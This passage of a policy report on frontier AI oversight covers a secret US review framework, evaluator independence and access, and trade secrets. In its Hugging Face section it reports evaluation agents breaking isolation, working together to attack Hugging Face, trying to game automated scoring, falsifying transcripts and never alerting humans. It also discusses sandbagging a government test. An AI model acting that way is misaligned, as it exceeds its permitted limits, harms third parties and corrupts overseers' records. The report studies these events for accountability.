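| When does it happen? | The government has up to 30 days before release and prefers a nearly finished model. | What the government would do if it found a serious problem |
| Who else gets early access? | "Trusted partners" do. | Who they are, and whether they include foreign governments |

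A threshold based on the state of the art rises whenever a better model appears. It will stop covering older models that are still dangerous unless officials also keep a fixed minimum. Raising the EU's compute threshold would have the same effect.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary review could hardly have reached those models anyway. The framework also excludes American open models, for which testing before release would be especially useful because a developer can't recall them afterward.

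Under one reported condition, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. This is stricter than most laws, and it would reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before release, which the EU's rules may not cover.

### Reasons for secrecy

The administration has given little public explanation. The framework is unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

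The Next Web criticizes the secrecy but also presents the national security argument that a published framework would show adversaries what the government checks and what it misses. A Semafor commentary adds that early access gives the government a head start in attacking and defending computer networks, an advantage it would want to keep private. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that some secrecy may be unavoidable.

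Secrecy can also make a test harder to cheat. A model that has seen the answers to a public test, as Astra might have, can score too high. In a government review, the danger is a score that is too low, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do badly on them while leaving similar abilities intact, and so stay below the threshold.

These arguments justify hiding the test's contents and perhaps the passing score, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding who conducts the review, how long it takes or what a developer can do if it disagrees. The Next Web makes a similar distinction, noting that such details would reveal little to an attacker.

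### Reasons for publication

In September, more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which also included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen on the left. They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest developers and leave open-source developers without knowledge of the framework's contents.

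A company that knows the rules can prepare secure storage for its model and plan a launch around a 30-day wait, while its competitors have to guess. Semafor reports that some in the industry fear companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about the review. Nolan reports that some also argue that leaving out open models could push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones.

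The disadvantage may be smaller than the coalition suggests. Forlini reports that several smaller companies attended the August meeting, and many developers of less advanced models will probably never need a review. But a company approaching the frontier needs to know the rules before it gets there.

Other critics care more about accountability. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned".

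The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and the legal authority behind it. The government responded with 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said they revealed the framework only "very partly". In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework was still unpublished a week later, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers.

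### The testing centre loses its public voice

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates frontier models and takes part in the White House review. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

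The centre used to publish some of its findings, such as a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with others on nine public benchmarks, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. In June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report and the response of White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, who called the work "a whole-of-government effort", which did not explain the pause.

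In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross was one of the officials who had ordered the pause. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

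By early November the centre had an acting director, who also ran its parent institute, and was still not publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that its officials had been told to answer informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on the risks.

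### A December deadline for outside auditors

The White House has also turned to private auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the chairs of its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for a nonbinding accord on 3 December. The signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December.

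This commitment depends on the date and on which companies signed, not on a model's capabilities. It also leaves little time to choose auditors carefully. The EU Code gives a public call of 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for evaluators, and that would take up nearly all of December. If the companies pick their own auditors, the accord could add a second opinion to the government's, but its value will depend on what those auditors are allowed to examine and publish.

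### Is a government tester independent?

CAISI is financially independent of AI companies because the government funds it. But the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence also include editorial control over the findings, which the pause on reports shows the centre lacks. Its staff depend on an administration that wants American companies to lead in AI and has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

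The UK AISI is also a government body, but it published its results for GPT-6 Astra and disclosed its own setup error. A government tester can be a useful outside check on developers if it is allowed to publish its findings and its superiors can't suppress unwelcome ones. Without those protections, it is better described as an adviser to the government than as an independent evaluator.

### When nobody can compare the decisions

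In June and July, the government removed Anthropic's models from the market, delayed OpenAI's and received Google's before release. The different treatment could be fair, since a threshold applied evenly would lead to different decisions about models with different abilities. It could also reflect the administration's dispute with Anthropic. An outsider would need to know the threshold and each model's score to tell which, but only the decisions are public.

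The Center for American Progress warns that officials could give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But secrecy prevents even an honest official from showing that a decision was fair. Zalando could challenge its designation under the Digital Services Act because it knew the 45 million threshold and how the Commission had counted its users. A developer can't make that kind of argument if it never learns the threshold for its model.

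The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and let developers go to court when the government restricts a model. Judges and congressional committees can examine classified evidence, so they could compare decisions without revealing the test. Smaller developers would still need a public description of the process to prepare for it.

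## The Hugging Face break-in: an outside investigation set off by an incident

In August 2026, three outside researchers published an investigation of a security incident at OpenAI. No law required the company to let them in, and the investigation was not triggered by a capability threshold.

The incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of AI agents in an evaluation using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many contacted one another and reached the internet, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models or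 applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Six days at OpenAI

In late July, METR was already urging AI companies to log such events and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) credits OpenAI with bringing the researchers into its own investigation while it was still under way.

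Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

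| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The team could not draw confident conclusions. |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The team found that most of the activity related to the attack was missing. |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The team had nearly all the relevant activity, and discovered that agents had falsified some records. |

The investigators found the gap by picking messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On the third visit the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages. Any auditor who depends on evidence the company selects could use a check like this. If the work had stopped after the two days first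 planned, the report would have been based on less than a third of the record.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercises had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May and went on compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

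The agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR therefore examined the models' behaviour but not the company's, so its work was not a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way under slightly different conditions. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

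OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed details of how the main model was trained and used, and allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

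METR also discloses that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for independence include editorial control, and METR had only partial control.

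### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The internal research model accounted for roughly 95% of those 700, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, for about 5%.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Early accounts had said they were trying to steal the answers to the exercises. Many of the agents had been given exercises that nobody could solve in the intended way, which gave them a reason to look for a way to cheat. ExploitGym's developers put the share of such exercises at 30 to 40%.

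The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the reasoning it saw was aimed at misleading the scoring system, not people.

These findings went well beyond what the public knew. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls seeing reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and assuming the reports might be garbled.

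### What they could not rule out

The agents could tamper with some of the evidence about themselves. METR saw no sign that any agent had erased all evidence of what it had done, but it can't rule this out, because a successful erasure might leave nothing to find.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it summarised an act without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The researchers checked what they could, but they expect some errors remain and cannot rule out that the model lied to them.

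A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped or what they would have done next. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Why California's law did not apply

Of the three state laws on frontier developers, only California's SB 53 was in force in July. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines as any of four things:

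1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, which the law defines on the same scale as Illinois does, becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count.

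The break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each part of that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after the news broke. The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, since ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. It was unclear at the time whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because the actual damage was so far from a catastrophe. They concluded it was "far from clear" whether the law applied.

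Jonathan Snow, an official at the California office that receives the reports, was more definite. He told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR's report, published 16 days later, contains evidence that agents had falsified records and often reasoned about getting past OpenAI's automated security checks. This evidence strengthens the argument that the agents used deception against their developer, but it does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased.

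So when the state decided that no report was due, the facts that bear on the definition were not yet public. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting exists to produce such information and should not depend on having it already.

A report would not have brought in an outside investigator anyway, because SB 53 doesn't require an outside investigation after an incident. The report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and that even the versions shared with the governor and legislature may omit what companies call trade secrets. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will leave the same doubt when they take effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB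 53.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act would have covered it

The federal bill would very probably have made the break-in reportable, because its definition includes loss of control even when nobody is hurt. OpenAI is also large enough for the Under Secretary to order an ad hoc assessment of it after an incident.

But that power is discretionary. An Under Secretary who was short of staff, or satisfied with OpenAI's explanation, could have ordered nothing, and the next outside review would have been the licensed assessor's regular report, up to six months away. An assessment under the bill could, however, have examined OpenAI's safeguards and corrective measures, which the agreement with METR did not allow METR to examine.

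### OpenAI's account and the California lawsuit

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's. The OpenAI report covers earlier events, including unauthorised communication between agents in May and an outage that agents caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the report as showing that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. No outside party helped judge how serious those failures were, because METR's agreement excluded them.

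California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, then announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, writes that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of them all and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that it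 had worked openly to address the problem, citing the "separate independent report" it had commissioned as an example.

That report is good evidence about one incident, but it can't show whether the complaint is right about the others, since the agreement kept METR from asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. If the complaint is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more of OpenAI's internal records than a state official with a subpoena did. Cooperation can give outsiders detailed evidence quickly, but the company decides which subjects that evidence covers. A company that expects a lawsuit also has reason to share less next time.

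### An event instead of a forecast

An incident trigger doesn't require predicting what a model might do, so it doesn't depend on good elicitation. The break-in showed what the agents were capable of and how they would use those capabilities without being told to. Few tests would have revealed that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents would organise themselves. An incident trigger also covers models that a company never releases, which a review before market entry may miss.

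People outside the company can also witness an incident, whereas they can rarely tell that a developer has misjudged a test score. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI identified itself as the source.

The review comes only after the harm, but a trigger that included near misses could start one sooner. According to METR's timeline, agents took control of an internal OpenAI system on 26 June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, paused some evaluations, and approved a restart on 7 July. Under a 72-hour rule that began with that investigation, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face peaked. But METR's team needed weeks to understand what had happened, so an early report would have prevented the attack only if the rule also kept the evaluations paused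 until an outside reviewer had examined the problem.

Whether an incident triggers a review also depends on the definition and on who applies it. Most losses of control happen inside the developer's own systems, where no victim can report them. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a costly review after each report would penalise the more careful company. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the lawsuit, which its spokesperson told Boone appeared to single out one company for a problem every major lab had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

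A broad definition would produce more incidents than evaluators could investigate in depth. If three people spent six days on site for each of 80 incidents, the visits would take 1,440 working days, or about six and a half years of one person's time, not counting the write-ups. At $400,000 per incident, the AI analysis would cost $32 million. Most incidents are surely simpler than this one, and METR proposed deeper investigation only for the most serious. Arnold and Llerena similarly want brief reports on a wide range of events and narrower definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Under either plan, someone has to decide which incidents deserve a full investigation from a short first report, usually written by the developer.

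## Trade secrets: what evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reports that in private talks with evaluators, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

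The companies worried most about embedded evaluators, who might take one company's secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reviews and approves reports from new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It removes confidential details, and evaluators can say so when the cuts are large.

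Accounts of the existing contracts conflict. Stan writes that a contract seen by Reuters lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that some contracts forbid this. The terms that METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have since made public fit the second account better, since they all let the company ask for redactions.

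### The companies' case

An embedded evaluator learns things that cost the developer a lot of money to find out. If a company spends $50 million on experiments and discovers that a promising training method doesn't work, an evaluator who later advises a rival could save it that money by sharing the result, without copying any files. Reuters points out that two AI developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public. Those valuations presumably depend on rivals being unable to catch up cheaply.

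Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company would rather give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

Thieves can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

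A right to redact can even increase what evaluators see. A company that expected the final report to reveal all its secrets would probably show evaluators much less than one that could remove details before publication. Anthropic's wish to check reports by newcomers also has some merit, since someone unfamiliar with its systems may misread them. But a company can correct errors without having to approve the report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual mistakes, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions.

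The secrets at stake include far more than the model itself, and evaluators have good reasons to ask for most of them.

| Secret | What a leak could lead to | Why an evaluator may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief could run the model and remove its safeguards. | To find out what the model can do without safeguards |
| Training methods | A rival could get similar results without paying for the failed experiments. | To check whether training rewarded cheating or deception |
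| Training data | A rival could copy the best sources, and private information could become public. | To check whether the model has already seen the test answers |
| Unreleased plans | A rival could copy a product or launch its own first. | To judge how soon a model may cross a capability threshold |
| Safeguard designs | An attacker could look for a way round them. | To check whether they work and cover every use of the model |

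### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's workspace with its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

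Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying for this work although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI set out its own principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it can also postpone bad news until after a product launch.

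On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's. Transluce has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, has published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

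| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, since October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, much like an employee's | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts |
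| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions. | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily admitting credible evaluators but has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and expects broader access in early 2027.

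The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was internal. If Transluce found a similar tendency in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

### What trade-secret law requires

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also be valuable because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted the same year, sets very similar conditions.

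A company can share trade secrets with employees, suppliers and lawyers and still be taking reasonable measures to protect them, as long as those people have a duty to keep them secret. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under carefully controlled terms. A developer can therefore show an evaluator its training methods under a confidentiality agreement without giving up its trade secret rights, but sharing them without an agreement would put those rights at risk.

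Publication is different because once the information is generally known, the owner may be able to sue whoever leaked it but can't make it secret again. The law also does little to stop evaluators from passing on what they remember. If an evaluator tells a rival that a certain method failed, the developer may never find out, and would struggle to prove it in court.

Trade-secret law does not give a company a general right to refuse a regulator. The EU directive expressly allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to authorities, or even to the public, in the public interest. In the United States, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential. But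 Monsanto could not claim compensation for data it submitted after the law had changed to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms when it applied for permission to sell its products.

A legislature that wants informative audit reports should therefore state in advance what the reports will make public. A court might treat an audit duty differently from Monsanto's case, because Monsanto chose to apply for a licence, while an audit law may apply to a developer simply because it trained a large model.

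### When the secret is also the safety finding

What a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters. This overlap makes redaction harder.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

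Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the speed of AI progress can mean that its models have crossed the research threshold. Readers would need the private figures to judge how close the models were to that threshold, but a competitor could use the same figures to estimate how much Anthropic gains from its own tools and how soon its next models might arrive.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect this.

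On the same day, METR published a wider study of Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts can't check whether METR chose the right one.

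Details of training cause the same problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage important work. METR at first objected that the report gave too little information about whether the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power. Anthropic then told METR more in private, including that an automatic scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor, which a reader with only Anthropic's public report would have had no reason to do.

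Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the field should not depend on private judgements like these. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Investors can trust an accountant's signature without seeing a company's books because accountants work to shared standards. AI evaluators don't yet have such standards, so their readers need the evidence more than investors do.

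### From queries to internal records

Evaluators can have several levels of access to a model and the company behind it:

1. **Queries.** The evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer does. This is black-box access.
2. **Scores.** The evaluator also sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers, which can show how close it came to a different one.
3. **Internal activity.** The evaluator sees the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it works out an answer. These can contain signs of things that the answer leaves out.
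4. **Weights.** The evaluator can retrain or alter the model, for instance to remove its refusals and find out what it can do without them. Access at this level is usually called white-box.
5. **Company records.** The evaluator can read training data, source code, monitoring logs and internal documents, and talk to staff.

A company can mix these levels. For example, OpenAI is giving Transluce the raw written reasoning of some models and selected safety documents, but has not promised unlimited access to its systems. Even the lowest level carries some risk for the developer. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary query access to extract training data or train a competing model on the answers.

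With more access, auditors also rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues reflect this in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The timing of access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research hopes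 to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted its argument, but the break-in does support that argument.

### Three simulated audits

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as auditors and trained them on examples with known answers. They looked for combinations of access, queries and network size (a proxy for the auditor's computing power) that gave equally good results.

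Such combinations show how much of one resource can make up for less of another. Suppose an auditor with 20 queries and full access is as accurate as one with 80 queries who sees only the answers. In that audit, a developer could offer 60 extra queries instead of access to the model's internals.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the model's response to one input as its response to another? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
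| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | From the prediction alone to the hidden layers | From the prediction alone to the hidden layers | From the text alone to the hidden layers |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
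| Size of the auditor | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger auditor | Access, especially to the early layers | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness result makes sense because an auditor needs many answers to estimate the gap between two averages accurately. If a model approves about half of each group, an auditor who compares 2 answers from each group will typically misjudge the gap by about 50 percentage points. With 50 answers from each group, the typical error falls to about 10 points. More detail about how the model produced a single answer does not make up for having too few answers.

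Manipulation is different because a false response can look normal. The early layers are closest to the input, so they probably show most clearly that the model was processing something else. For lies, the first hidden layer the auditor could see made the crucial difference, while more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly. When the auditor had to recognise kinds of lies absent from its training, a larger auditor still helped, but extra access did not always help.

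These results are better evidence of which resources matter for each question than of how much a real audit would need. The fairness task's classifiers had only five inputs each. The four language models are much more realistic, but their weights are public and they are well behind frontier models. The simulated auditors also learned from thousands of examples with known answers, which a real auditor rarely has. A better method might achieve more with the same resources. None of the three tasks tested for a dangerous capability or examined how a company makes decisions.

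The study qualifies an argument made by Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors who can only send queries may miss rare failures and can't reliably find out why a model behaves as it does. Access to the weights lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, while documents and code let them examine how the developer built it.

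Goyal and colleagues cite another experiment that supports Casper's side. A team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team that could only query the model did not. The evidence suggests that queries may be enough to measure a model's average behaviour, but not when the model or its developer may be hiding something. A compliance audit also needs records and interviews, which are more useful than a model's weights for checking a company's promises.

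### On-site review

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to keep sensitive material within the company. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work on company-provided devices, so sensitive files need not leave the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The other members then have to trust their colleagues' judgement of it.

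Working on site makes evaluators dependent on their host. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval. To make up for this, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Observers would make it harder for evaluators to copy files, but couldn't stop them from remembering what they read. Observers might also discourage employees from talking openly about a problem. OpenAI already limits how evaluators can use such conversations. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can publish information from a discussion with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This rule keeps casual remarks from appearing as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out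 of the report. Apollo Research may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Embedding evaluators also takes up a large share of a small workforce. Six people at one company would be 12 to 29% of METR's specialised staff, based on Brundage and colleagues' headcount estimate.

### Secure enclaves and AI readers

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer's hardware. It keeps data private even from the machine's owner and prevents the owner from secretly replacing the program they agreed to run. In principle, a developer could load its model into an enclave and an evaluator could load its test, without the evaluator seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. This would also suit a government that wants to keep its tests classified.

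*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains why this double-blind evaluation is difficult. An enclave normally protects one customer from an untrustworthy cloud provider, but here it has to protect two users of the same machine from each other. That works well if both can read the whole program beforehand. For example, two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their fortunes if they agreed on a program that compares the two numbers and prints only the richer one's name.

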